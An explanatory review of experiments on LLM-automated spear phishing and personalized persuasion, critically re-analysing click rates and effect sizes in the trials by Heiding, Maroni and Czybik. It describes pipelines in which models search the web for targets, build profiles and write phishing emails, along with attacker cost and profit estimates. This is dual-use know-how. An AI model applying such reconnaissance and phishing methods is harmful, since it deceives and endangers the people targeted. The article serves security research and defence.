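# Target profiling data in experiments on AI spear phishing and personalized persuasion

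## What target profiling data is and how its effect is measured

The glossary of the US standards institute NIST describes phishing as an attempt to get sensitive data, such as bank account numbers, through an email or website whose author poses as a legitimate business or a reputable person. In most phishing, the sender sends the same message to many people. Spear phishing uses a deceptive message tailored to one recipient, which requires information such as where the person works, what they work on, and who they work with. Before large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), somebody had to look up this information and write each message by hand, which made spear phishing slow and expensive.

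Personalized persuasion also uses profiling data about the target, but its aim is to change an opinion, such as one about school uniforms or a tax, and it need not deceive anyone. Researchers also call it microtargeting, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, define as tailoring messages to an individual or a group to make the messages more persuasive.

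In experiments on AI spear phishing and personalized persuasion, a model writes to or talks with a person it has some information about. This information is the target profile. The main result is usually how well the model did with a profile, but many designs cannot measure how much the profile contributed.

### Kinds of profile data

Demographic facts are the simplest kind of profiling data, and the opinion experiments rely on them. Salvi and colleagues surveyed participants on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, and in some debates passed the six answers to the opponent, who was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected much more, including ideology, political knowledge, trust in AI, and the participant's starting opinion on the issue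 and written reasons for it. The written reasons seem to merit separate treatment because they give the persuader actual claims to answer, while a fact such as age only supports a guess about which arguments might work.

Personality scores come from questionnaires, most often on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), describes an experiment in which Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase political advertisements to suit these traits.

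Workplace details matter more for phishing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States for their employer, name, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a short description of a shared project. They gave the model these details in four cumulative steps, from the employer alone to the full set. A stranger may have trouble finding the coworker's name or the project, which an employee can type into a form in seconds.

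A person's web footprint is whatever public pages reveal about them. Security specialists call collecting this material open-source intelligence, or OSINT. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) describe a search tool they built for their trial, which drew on social media, personal websites and workplace pages and wrote up the results under headings such as interests, professional profile and colleagues. They also grade personalization by depth. A "semi-personalized" email reflects where a person works or studies and in what field, and a "hyper-personalized" one reflects recent projects, specific interests and collaborators.

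Finally, a model can infer attributes that a person never stated. Salvi and colleagues report that earlier research has done this from Facebook likes, status updates, Reddit and Twitter posts, and pictures liked on Flickr. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) uses public Instagram posts and sorts the usable material into location, relationships, interests, sentiment and events. It contrasts this changing context with fixed facts such as job title and employer. Inference adds a source of error that surveys mostly lack, because people generally know their own age and politics, while a model may guess them wrongly from their posts.

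A large profile does not guarantee a heavily personalized message. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues counted the named people, places, organizations and similar items in the profiles and the emails. The profiles contained about eight or nine, and the emails contained 17 to 50, most of which the model had made up. Only one or two details specific to the target carried over from the profile to the email. So "more personalization" in an experiment can mean either more information available to the model or more information in the text. Francia and colleagues use it in the first sense.

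### Who assembles the profile

An attacker who wants to use personal information has to find the right person, gather and select facts, write the message, and get a response. Reconnaissance is finding and compiling the information before contacting the target. Experiments differ in how much of the reconnaissance they leave to the model.

With a supplied profile, the experimenters give the model information about the target, usually from a survey the target filled in. Salvi and colleagues and Francia and colleagues both used supplied profiles. The model still selects which facts to use and how to use them, but it cannot profile the wrong person or fail to find information.

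A seeded search starts from identifying facts that the experimenters provide. Heiding and colleagues asked volunteers for their affiliation and field at sign-up (for example, "computer science major at Stanford") and gave the answers to the search tool. They say these extra facts "made it easy" to identify the correct target, even when the name was common. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, gave their software only an email address, and ran data collection, profiling and email writing as separate steps. An email address is still a strong clue, because a page that displays it is very probably about its owner.

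A self-gathered profile is one that the model or its software assembles by searching or by inference. A profile from a seeded search is also self-gathered, but the seed helps the model identify the target. Without a seed, the model must also work out which of several people with the same name is the target.

| Arrangement | Finding the person | Gathering and selecting facts | Writing the message |
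|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied profile | Experimenters | Experimenters gather; the model chooses among the facts it has | Model |
| Seeded search | Model, with identifying facts from the experimenters | Model | Model |
| Self-gathered profile, no seed | Model | Model | Model |

Some experiments do not fit a single row of the table. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues chose the Instagram accounts and collected the posts themselves, and the model then inferred personal details from the posts. Their experiment therefore tests the model's inference and writing, but not its ability to search for a person.

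Studies also differ in how they measure the target's response, regardless of who built the profile. Heiding and colleagues and Czybik and colleagues sent emails to real inboxes and counted clicks. Francia and colleagues asked people what they would do with messages they knew were simulated. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues did not send any of their generated emails to the targets. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests for language models, one model generates a victim profile with an occupation, interests and a locale, and another simulates the victim in the conversation. This setup is quick and cheap to repeat, but it involves neither real reconnaissance nor a real person's reaction.

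*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes that people who assess AI models for dangerous capabilities look for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take the most time, effort and knowledge or are hardest to scale. It treats reconnaissance as a separate stage. When Heiding and colleagues did all the work by hand for four targets, research took an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds per person and writing took 10 minutes and 10 seconds. On those figures research was about 70% of the work, though four targets is a tiny sample. An experiment that supplies a profile skips the research, so its success rate may be higher than an attacker starting from nothing would reach.

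For the same reason, if a supplied profile of accurate survey answers adds little, a model's guesses at those answers are unlikely to add more. This reasoning doesn't apply to other kinds of data, such as web search results, which may reveal a current project that no demographic survey would have asked about.

### The personalization effect

The personalization effect is the outcome with the target profile minus the outcome without it, for the same model, population and type of message. If any of these three also changes, the difference can include other effects. A better model may write better emails whatever information it has about the recipient. People with long public web pages may treat their email differently from people with none. A conference invitation and a password warning will probably draw different click rates even if neither is personalized.

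In an example with invented numbers, researchers send four kinds of email, each to 200 people drawn at random from the same population.

| Email | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 10 | 5% |
| Model without a profile | 36 | 18% |
| Model with a profile | 42 | 21% |
| Human expert with a profile | 48 | 24% |

The model's phishing emails had a click rate of 21% with a profile of the recipient and 18% without one, so the personalization effect is three percentage points. The other 13 points of the 16-point gap between the model's personalized email and spam were present without any information about the recipient. It is also accurate to report that personalized AI phishing got more than four times the clicks of spam and came within three points of a human expert. Those comparisons are useful for showing what the model can do with a profile, but they don't isolate the profile's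 effect. If the model had managed only 6% without a profile, both comparisons would be the same, but the personalization effect would be 15 points.

Heiding and colleagues compared their AI-written emails with ordinary spam and with emails by human experts, but had no group in which the same model wrote without a profile. Czybik and colleagues included generic emails written by GPT-4o, but used smaller models running on their own machines to write the personalized ones. Most recipients of the generic emails were also staff about whom the search had found nothing. Francia and colleagues used one model throughout, but even their lowest level of personalization names the employer, so they measure what further detail adds to a slightly personalized message.

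Readers can easily lose track of which comparison a figure comes from, even when a paper states it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites Salvi and colleagues for an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion over a persuader without personal data. That figure compares GPT-4 with a profile to human debaters without one. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, report a 48.7% increase for GPT-4 with a profile over GPT-4 without one, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. The control group in *Successive Training Stages* reads a neutral text, so that study's design cannot separate the effect of personal data from the effect of reading any argument.

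Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) used a cleaner design in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote both the targeted and the untargeted political messages. In their later *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that other models or methods might well get a larger persuasive effect from the same personal data.

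Some experiments add a mismatched message, which is as specific as a matched one but tailored to a profile other than the recipient's. If the two do equally well, the benefit probably comes from vivid detail, and knowledge of the recipient contributes little.

### Reading the outcome measures

**Click rate** is the share of recipients who click the link in a message. The denominator can be messages sent or messages delivered, and the choice matters when many addresses are dead. Czybik and colleagues sent 3,310 emails personalized by a model, of which 3,177 were delivered and 330 drew a click, or 10.0% of those sent and 10.4% of those delivered. Their generic model-written email was sent to 2,165 people, reached 1,735 and got 65 clicks, or 3.0% of those sent and 3.7% of those delivered. They say they use delivered emails as the denominator, but the 10.0% they report for personalized emails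 is based on emails sent, while the 3.7% for the generic email is based on emails delivered. The personalized emails' click rate was about 2.8 times the generic email's when both are based on emails delivered, and about 3.3 times when both are based on emails sent.

A click is also something a person does, rather than something they say they would do. Francia and colleagues measured the latter, which they call click intention.

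Persuasion experiments usually measure **attitude change**. Researchers typically ask participants how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare people who heard from the model with people who did not. If the two groups average 58 and 50 afterwards, the model's effect is eight points, which papers commonly report as percentage points. The personalization effect is the difference between the model's effect with a profile and its effect without one. If the model moves people by eight points with a profile and by seven without, the personalization effect is one point. An average doesn't show whether everybody shifted a little or a few people shifted a lot.

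A separate measure is how persuasive people say they found a message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as distinct outcomes. It cites experiments on conversations about charity in which a chatbot's style changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

**Odds ratios** take more getting used to. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. "50% higher odds" is an odds ratio of 1.5. To turn that into probabilities one needs a starting point:

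- From 20%, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.375, and the new probability is 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.
- From 50%, the odds go from 1 to 1.5, and the new probability is 60%.
- From 2%, the new probability is about 3%.

The same odds ratio can thus mean an increase of seven percentage points, ten points or one point. The number of people who clicked or changed their minds rises by less than 50%, though by close to that when the outcome is rare. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, the odds are those of ending above a given point on a five-point agreement scale rather than at or below it.

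An odds ratio from a statistical model can also differ from the one implied by the raw percentages. In the experiment by Francia and colleagues, participants said they would open the link for 31.9% of the messages with the least workplace detail and 43.0% of those with the most. Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.6, but the published figure is 2.29 because the model gives each participant a separate baseline willingness to click. When people differ a lot in that willingness, the odds ratio for a given individual is larger than the one for the pooled group. Both are correct, but applying 2.29 to the 31.9% would predict 52%, well above the 43.0% that participants reported.

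A **confidence interval** shows how far chance could have moved an estimate. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. If the interval for an odds ratio includes 1, or the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a sizeable one. Francia and colleagues estimate an odds ratio of 1.41 for adding the recipient's name and job title to the employer's name, with an interval from 0.94 to 2.11. This result is compatible with both a slight drop in the odds of stated clicking and a doubling of them. The interval for the full set of details is 1.52 to 3.43, which excludes 1.

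The invented phishing trial shows why this is a particular problem for personalization. With 200 people per group, the 16-point gap between the model's personalized email and spam has an interval of roughly 10 to 22 points, which is well above zero. The three-point personalization effect has an interval from about −5 to +11, which includes zero. With 2,000 people per group and the same click rates, that interval would shrink to between 0.5 and 5.5 points.

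## Small phishing trials in which the model researched its targets

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which language models looked up real people online and then emailed them. It is the journal version of the group's 2024 preprint, with the same click rates and a fuller account of the emails. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the searches and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the messages, so the results are for models from 2024.

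### Click rates in the four groups

The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or a donation. At sign-up, participants stated where they worked or studied and in what field. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails but did not mention phishing or click tracking. They then randomly assigned the participants to four groups.

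The control group got an email adapted from real spam, which advertised a research workshop that charged a fee. The "human expert" group got an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, which the researchers wrote using published advice on phishing and persuasion. For the third group, the software researched each person and wrote and sent the email without human help. The fourth group's emails came from the same software, but two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before each email went out.

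| Email | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Model, fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Model, with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The counts follow from the percentages, which Heiding and colleagues also give to one decimal place. Elsewhere they report 25 people in the automated group and 26 in the edited one, but the click rates match only if those two numbers are swapped. The intervals are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples.

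The automated emails clearly did better than the spam, with a click rate 42 percentage points higher (interval about 17 to 61). The headline finding that they performed "on par with human experts" is much less certain. The two click rates are almost identical, but the interval for the difference extends about 26 points in either direction, so the data are compatible with the model being a good deal worse or better than the experts.

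In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues also report that only 60 of the 101 participants were active after signing up, meaning that they claimed the gift card or donation within a week or clicked the link. They suggest that some participants rarely check their email and that the real click rates might be higher. Dividing the 44 clicks by the 60 active participants gives 73%, but this is probably too high because the 60 include everyone who clicked and exclude anyone who read the email, ignored it and never claimed the reward.

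Recruitment may also have raised some of the click rates, which would explain part of the gap between the spam and the other emails. Participants expected targeted emails based on the details they had just provided, so an email about research in their field could have looked like the one they had signed up for. An email about a workshop with a fee fits that expectation less well.

### Profile quality and cost

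The search started from the sign-up answers and usually stopped after two to five sources. The researchers graded 88% of the profiles as correct and sufficient, 8% as describing the right person but with little useful information, and 4% as describing somebody else. If those percentages cover all 51 people who got a model-written email, they correspond to 45, 4 and 2 people.

The low rate of wrong identities is partly due to the seed data. An attacker would have the same help when working from a university directory, but not from a bare list of email addresses.

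In their discussion, Heiding and colleagues compare the 88% with 25% for 2023 as evidence of fast progress. But their results table has no 2023 figure for profiles. The 25% is the share of 2023 emails whose text needed no changes, and for 2024 emails that share is 71%.

Human corrections made little difference to the click rate. The group sent human-edited model emails and the group sent unedited ones each produced 14 clicks, and the edited group's rate was two percentage points higher only because it had one fewer member. The researchers corrected the profile for 8% of the emails in the edited group and the text for 48%, and three quarters of the text changes involved only one or a few words.

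Research and writing by hand took about 34 minutes per target, while the automated version cost about four cents in model fees. Heiding and colleagues use these figures in a model of a phisher's profits. The expected revenue from one email is

*m* × *p* × *q*

where *m* is the payoff from a successful attack, *p* is the probability of a click and *q* is the probability that a click leads to a payoff. The model then subtracts fixed costs and the value of the phisher's time. The researchers set *m* at $136 from industry estimates and take *p* from the trial. They found no credible estimate of *q* for phishing, so they borrow conversion rates from marketing, which run from 0.6% in the worst-performing industry to 7.9% in the best, with a median of 2.35%.

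A phisher who could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour would, at the median *q*, make $98.00 an hour above that wage with automated phishing and $1.20 above it with expert phishing. The click rates are practically the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from time. The calculation assumes that an automated email takes one minute and an expert one takes 30.

The 30-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the trial, because everyone in the expert group got the same text. Half an hour spread over 24 recipients is 75 seconds each, and at that rate the expert email would bring in about $80 an hour. Heiding and colleagues argue that a single email would do badly with a larger and more varied audience. That seems right, but it means the advantage of automation depends heavily on how similar the targets are.

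The researchers also estimate that building the tool takes 260 hours, worth $16,120. To recover that cost, an attacker paid at the global average wage would have to email 2,832 people at the highest *q* or 45,860 at the lowest. In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues put the range at 2,859 to 54,123 because they valued the phisher's time at a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much personalization must raise the click rate for research to pay for itself. At the median *q*, a click is worth about $3.20. Automated search and writing together cost four cents, so the search pays for itself if it raises the click rate by about 1.25 percentage points. Research by hand takes over 23 minutes, which costs about 88 cents even at the global average wage, so it would have to raise the rate by about 28 points. Once somebody has built the tool, it therefore makes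 sense to research every target even if the profile helps only slightly.

### The missing comparison

Heiding and colleagues did not include a group in which Claude wrote emails without a profile, and none of their comparisons can substitute for one. Their lowest grade of personalization, below semi-personalized and hyper-personalized, is for emails with little or no personalization, such as a request to update software that the recipient may not use.

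The control email belongs near the bottom of this scale, though its mention of a research workshop made it slightly relevant to people at a university. It also had a different writer and a different offer from the model's emails, and either difference could change the click rate by itself.

The expert email is semi-personalized and the model's emails are hyper-personalized, so they differ in both author and depth of research. Equal click rates could result if Claude and the researchers write equally well and the extra detail adds nothing, or if the researchers write better phishing emails but Claude's more detailed profiles make up the difference.

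The experts' email contained nothing about any individual except the recipient's name. The experts knew that the recipients were students and researchers from many disciplines, and wrote an offer that would suit nearly all of them. Their email drew as many clicks as emails based on individual web searches, which suggests that knowing what group a person belongs to may provide much of the benefit of researching them individually.

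A formatting fault makes even this reading shaky. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a link meant to cover a few words made the rest of the message clickable too. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, or 73% (the paper rounds down to 72%). In an appendix, Heiding and colleagues compare this with the 54% for the whole expert group, which includes the faulty emails. It is better to compare it with the rate for the other 13 recipients, five of whom clicked (38%).

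If 38% is the true click rate for the expert email without the fault, the automated emails did 15 points better. The interval for that difference runs from about −16 to +42 points, so the data don't establish which did better. The researchers say the effect of the fault is not statistically significant. The corrected comparison isn't significant either, since chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. They speculate that the big link drew more attention or that the mistake made the sender seem human. Eight of the 13 clicks behind the "human expert" benchmark came from emails with the fault.

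The participants' explanations give some support to the idea that profiles helped. The researchers asked everyone why they had or had not clicked, and sorted the free-text answers into categories. In each of the two groups that got model-written emails, about 40% of the answers mentioned personalization as a reason to trust the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

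These percentages are weak evidence of cause. People who clicked answered right away, while the others answered about a week after getting the email. Only three people in the control group clicked, so few could explain why they had trusted the email. The researchers also chose the categories together, without coding the answers independently, and acknowledge that other people might have sorted them differently. About a fifth of the answers in the expert group credited personalization, although everyone in that group received the same email, so an email can evidently feel personal without much research by the sender.

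A fifth group, sent emails that Claude wrote without a profile, would have separated the effect of the profile from that of Claude's writing, but the sample would still have been too small. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a large effect, which was reasonable for a comparison with spam. With about 25 people per group, though, a trial has the customary 80% chance of detecting a personalization effect only if the effect is around 35 percentage points or more. Detecting a rise from 44% to 54% would take about 390 people per group, and Czybik and colleagues had well over that number in their university trial.

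### Starting from an email address alone

In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2025) gave the software only an email address. The software, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, guessed the owner's name from the address and looked for matching social media accounts. It then picked the most plausible owner, chose a topic from that person's public posts and wrote the email.

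Each of these steps can go wrong, and Maroni tested them separately before emailing anyone. The software guessed names better for some kinds of address than others. Company addresses tend to follow a pattern, and for 2,000 internal addresses from Enron, a US company whose staff emails are a standard research dataset, the guesses included the right name 91% of the time. The figure was 47% for 1,821 outside addresses in the same dataset and 56% for 152 addresses from personal websites and blogs.

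Finding the right accounts was also difficult. On LinkedIn, the software found the correct profile in 57% of cases and picked the wrong one in 11%. On Instagram, it found the correct profile in 35% of cases and picked the wrong one in 26%. In another 12% of Instagram cases, it found an account for someone who had not listed one. When it had to choose between several candidate names, it chose correctly 51% of the time.

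These errors carried over into the emails. Maroni judged that the chosen topic suited the actual person in only 50.5% of cases, although it suited the profile the software had found in 85.5%.

For the trial, Maroni recruited 28 students through courses on cybersecurity and machine learning and sent each of them a personalized email. Another 28 engineering students, from a list supplied by the university's IT department, were sent a generic email based on a real phishing message, and one of these emails bounced.

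Eight of the 28 people who received personalized emails clicked (29%, confidence interval 15% to 47%), compared with one of the 27 who received the generic email (4%, confidence interval 1% to 18%). The difference of 25 percentage points has a confidence interval of about 5 to 44, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of personalization, however. Gemini wrote the personalized emails and the generic one came from a real phishing campaign, so the writer and the type of offer changed along with the profile. The groups also came from different sources, and the generic emails went out about three weeks after the personalized ones. The students in the personalized group had agreed to let the researchers process their public data and knew they might receive a message. Maroni thinks this made them more cautious, so the trial understates the danger.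 That is plausible for cybersecurity students, but people who expect a message from a study may also be more willing to open it.

Maroni then divided the 28 personalized emails according to what the software had got right.

| Personalized emails | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| Wrong name | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Relevant topic | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| Irrelevant or generic topic | 1 of 14 | 7% |

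Maroni concludes from the first two rows that the correct name appears to be a necessary condition for success. The five people in the wrong-name group are too few to show that. If the name made no difference, all eight clicks would still fall among the 23 correctly named recipients about 16% of the time. The interval for the wrong-name group's click rate is zero to 43%, which includes the other group's rate. Getting someone's name wrong probably reduces clicks, but the trial provides little evidence of how much.

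The result for topics is stronger, with a gap of 43 points and an interval from about 9 to 67. It is also the closest either trial comes to measuring the effect of personalization, because the same model wrote all 28 emails to people recruited in the same way. But topics were not assigned at random. A student got a relevant topic if the software found the right accounts and those accounts contained enough material, and students who post a lot in public may be more inclined to click. The comparison group also mixes emails on the wrong topic with emails on a generic one, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from good information helping and how much from bad information hurting.

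The 50% click rate for relevant topics is close to the 54% that Heiding and colleagues got with profiles that were nearly all about the right person, so the thinner seed could have lowered the overall click rate mainly by causing more mistakes about who the target was and what interested them. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the group had only 14 people and the studies differed in their models, countries and recruits.

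Wrong details can also alert the target. Three students replied to their personalized emails, and nobody replied to the generic one. One student pointed out that the name was wrong, another said they did not have the interest attributed to them, and the third identified the message as phishing.

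## A phishing trial on 7,700 university employees

Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, and presented the results at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. Their trial was large enough to detect a much smaller effect than the two small trials could. Their headline result is that personalization almost triples the click rate, but a fairer comparison, using counts from their appendix, gives a smaller effect.

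### How the trial worked

The researchers ran the trial as part of the university's existing phishing awareness training, and staff could not opt out. A week before the first phishing email, all staff received a message announcing an exercise in the coming weeks, without exact dates. The university exempted the phishing emails from its spam filter, so the click rates apply to emails that reach an inbox.

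The software searched the web for each employee's email address and read the first five results. It found information about 4,010 people (51.8%) and nothing about the other 3,731. For each of the people it found, small open models running on the researchers' own hardware summarized the results in a profile, chose a plausible sender from a fixed list of invented academics and institutions, and wrote an email. Most of the emails were conference invitations, collaboration requests or seminar announcements. The process took about 45 seconds and cost three cents per person.

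The researchers compared four kinds of email:

- The models' personalized emails went to 3,310 of the people with public data.
- A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personalized emails to 100 people, chosen at random from those with public data. The researcher had five minutes to read five websites about each person and two minutes to write, and used the same invented senders as the models.
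- GPT-4o wrote a generic email inviting staff to a survey about the university's internal communications. The researchers picked it from three drafts.
- The other generic email, written by a person, asked staff to change their password for the university's file-sharing service. It closely followed the emails in earlier training exercises.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
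| Personalized by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

All the rates in the table are shares of emails delivered, so the first differs from the 10.0% Czybik and colleagues report.

### The effect among people with public data

The abstract says that personalized emails "almost" tripled the click rate, and the paper gives the factor as 2.74. That matches the click rate for all personalized emails (354 clicks from 3,276 delivered) divided by the rate for all generic emails (144 from 3,653). It therefore includes the 24 clicks on human-written emails, although the paper presents it as the gain from using language models. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* (2026), an announcement from the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives the factor as 2.4, although its subtitle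 says "three times as effective". Dividing 10.0% by 4.1%, the rate for the human-written generic email, gives 2.4.

Leaving out the human-written personalized emails only reduces the ratio from 2.74 to 2.64. The bigger problem is that everyone who got a personalized email had public data online, while 85% of the people who got a generic one did not.

People with public data were more likely to click on the same generic emails. Their click rate was 5.9% (32 of 547), compared with 3.6% (112 of 3,106) for people without public data, a ratio of 1.6 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). The trial doesn't show why, but some of the people without public data may hardly use their university accounts, since emails to them also bounced more often.

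To avoid this problem, the researchers randomly selected 600 people with public data to get generic emails. Half got the survey invitation and half got the password request. Because the selection was random, these 600 are the right comparison group for the people who got personalized emails.

| Comparison | Personalized | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 10.8% | 3.9% | 2.74 |
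| Without the human-written personalized emails | 10.4% | 3.9% | 2.64 |
| Only people with public data | 10.4% | 5.9% | 1.78 |

The interval for the last ratio is 1.25 to 2.52, which excludes both no effect and the headline figure. Personalized emails did about 4.5 percentage points better, with an interval of 2.0 to 6.5. Using emails sent as the denominator would make little difference, giving a ratio of 1.87.

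For people with public data, the appendix gives subtotals of 6.0% for the generic survey invitation and 4.7% for the generic password request. These are labeled as shares of emails delivered, but they match shares of emails sent (18 of 300 and 14 of 300). The shares of emails delivered are 6.8% and 4.9%, respectively.

Personalized emails got 2.1 times the click rate of the password request (interval 1.2 to 3.5), but only 1.5 times that of the survey invitation, with an interval that includes 1 (0.96 to 2.4). The survey invitation is arguably the closer comparison, because a language model wrote it and the password request looked like the emails staff had seen in earlier training. The result therefore depends quite heavily on pooling the two generic emails, which seems reasonable given how few clicks each of them got. But when the comparison is limited to people with public data, there is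 less support for Czybik and colleagues' claim that the effect is consistent whichever generic email one uses.

### Differences in topic and writer

Even the ratio of 1.78 doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, because the emails also differed in topic. An invitation to a conference offers the recipient something, while a password request or a staff survey is a chore. Topic can make a large difference without personalization. Ho, Mirian and colleagues report in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* on ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to over 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization. According to the trade publication HR Dive, 1.8% of the employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. The second rate is 17 times the first, although neither email contained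 anything about the individual recipient.

Click rates also varied in the earlier exercises at TU Braunschweig, though much less. In 2024, 5.3% of academic staff clicked in a password email about Outlook, and 7.0% of other staff clicked in one about the video service Webex. If the researchers had chosen a generic email with a 7% click rate among people with public data, the ratio would have been about 1.5.

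GPT-4o was a larger model than those that wrote the personalized emails, and the researchers chose the best of its three drafts. They sent nearly all the personalized emails as generated, removing only four for inappropriate content. If writing quality matters, these differences probably made personalization look less effective than it was.

A third difference is that the generic emails were identical and the personalized ones were not. When hundreds of colleagues get the same email, one person who recognizes it as phishing can warn the others. An attacker would benefit from varying the text to avoid this, but the variations need not have anything to do with the recipient.

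The sizes of these three differences are unknown, so the true personalization effect could be smaller or larger than 1.78. A comparison group that received messages written for other employees, from the same set of senders, would have removed all three differences. A generic conference invitation written by the small models would have been nearly as useful.

### The effect across the whole workforce

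The ratio of 1.78 applies to people the software could profile, who were about half the staff. Suppose an attacker has the full list of addresses. Sending everyone a generic email, at the rates in the trial, would get clicks from

0.518 × 5.9% + 0.482 × 3.6% = 4.8%

of recipients. Sending personalized emails to everyone with public data and generic ones to the rest would get clicks from

0.518 × 10.4% + 0.482 × 3.6% = 7.1%.

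Personalization would therefore raise the number of clicks across the workforce by about half (ratio 1.5, interval 1.2 to 1.9). If all 7,741 emails arrived, that would be roughly 550 clicks instead of 370, a click rate of about 7%. Applying the headline factor of 2.74 to the whole workforce would give a rate of about 13%.

The relevant ratio depends on how the attacker got the addresses. Czybik and colleagues imagine an attacker who collects them from public web pages. Nearly every address on such a list would have some public data attached, because the attacker found it on a public page, so the ratio of 1.78 would apply to almost the whole list. The workforce figure is a better guide for an attacker with a leaked staff directory. Either attacker might profile more people with a better search, since the trial's search covered only five results per address and skipped sites such as LinkedIn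 that are harder to read automatically.

Personalizing 3,310 emails at three cents each costs about $100. A 4.5-point difference in click rate among the 3,177 that arrived amounts to about 144 additional clicks, so each additional click costs roughly 70 cents.

Czybik and colleagues point out that a single compromised account is often enough to get into an organization's systems. By that standard, a generic campaign against thousands of people already succeeds many times over, so personalization matters more when there are few targets. If 20 recipients with public data each decided independently whether to click, the chance of at least one click would be about 70% with generic emails and 89% with personalized ones.

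### Why longer profiles did not help

Czybik and colleagues also split the people with public data into three groups of about equal size by the length of the profile the software had written about them. They measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. They expected longer profiles to produce more effective emails, but the click rate was about the same for short and medium profiles and half as high for long ones.

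| Profile length | Personalized by models | Generic, both kinds | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 476 tokens) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 (1.2 to 4.3) |
| Medium (477 to 656) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 (1.0 to 3.2) |
| Long (over 656) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.2) |

The drop for long profiles is far too large to be chance, and there is no clear sign that personalization helped in this group.

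Medium profiles did no better than short ones, which isn't surprising because a "short" profile could still run to about 350 words, far more than an email needs. Help Net Security's *Public Instagram posts provide raw material for AI phishing campaigns* (2026) describes a similar ceiling in the Instagram study by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, where useful information leveled off after about five posts. A ceiling would explain why extra data adds nothing, but it wouldn't explain why the click rate falls by half.

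**The researchers' explanation** is that the models made worse use of long profiles. They compared the wording at each step of the process with three measures:

- Similarity between the web text and the profile, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell as profiles got longer. The 60th percentile was 0.40 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.20 for long ones.
- The median share of the profile's tokens that reappeared in the email was 18% for short and medium profiles and 17% for long ones.
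- The third measure was the overlap between the 15 most common words in the profile and the 15 most common in the email. It was very low (0.1 or less) for 65% of emails from short profiles, 62% from medium ones and 70% from long ones.

They conclude that with a long profile, the models paraphrased more and drifted from the subject, so the emails became less specific and less convincing.

These measures don't seem strong enough to support that conclusion. The first changes most between short and medium profiles, where the click rate hardly changes. The differences in the other two are small compared with the halving of the click rate. The second is also a misleading measure of how personal an email is, because it is a share of the profile. Taking the medians at face value, emails from long profiles contained more profile text, at least 112 tokens (17% of the profile) compared with at most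 86 (18%) for short profiles.

A direct test would check whether the emails with less overlap got fewer clicks within each group. Czybik and colleagues couldn't do this because the university's personnel council required the click data to be anonymous, so they could not link clicks to individuals. Outsiders can't do it either, since the researchers cannot release the data, and they share their code only with security institutions and academic collaborators.

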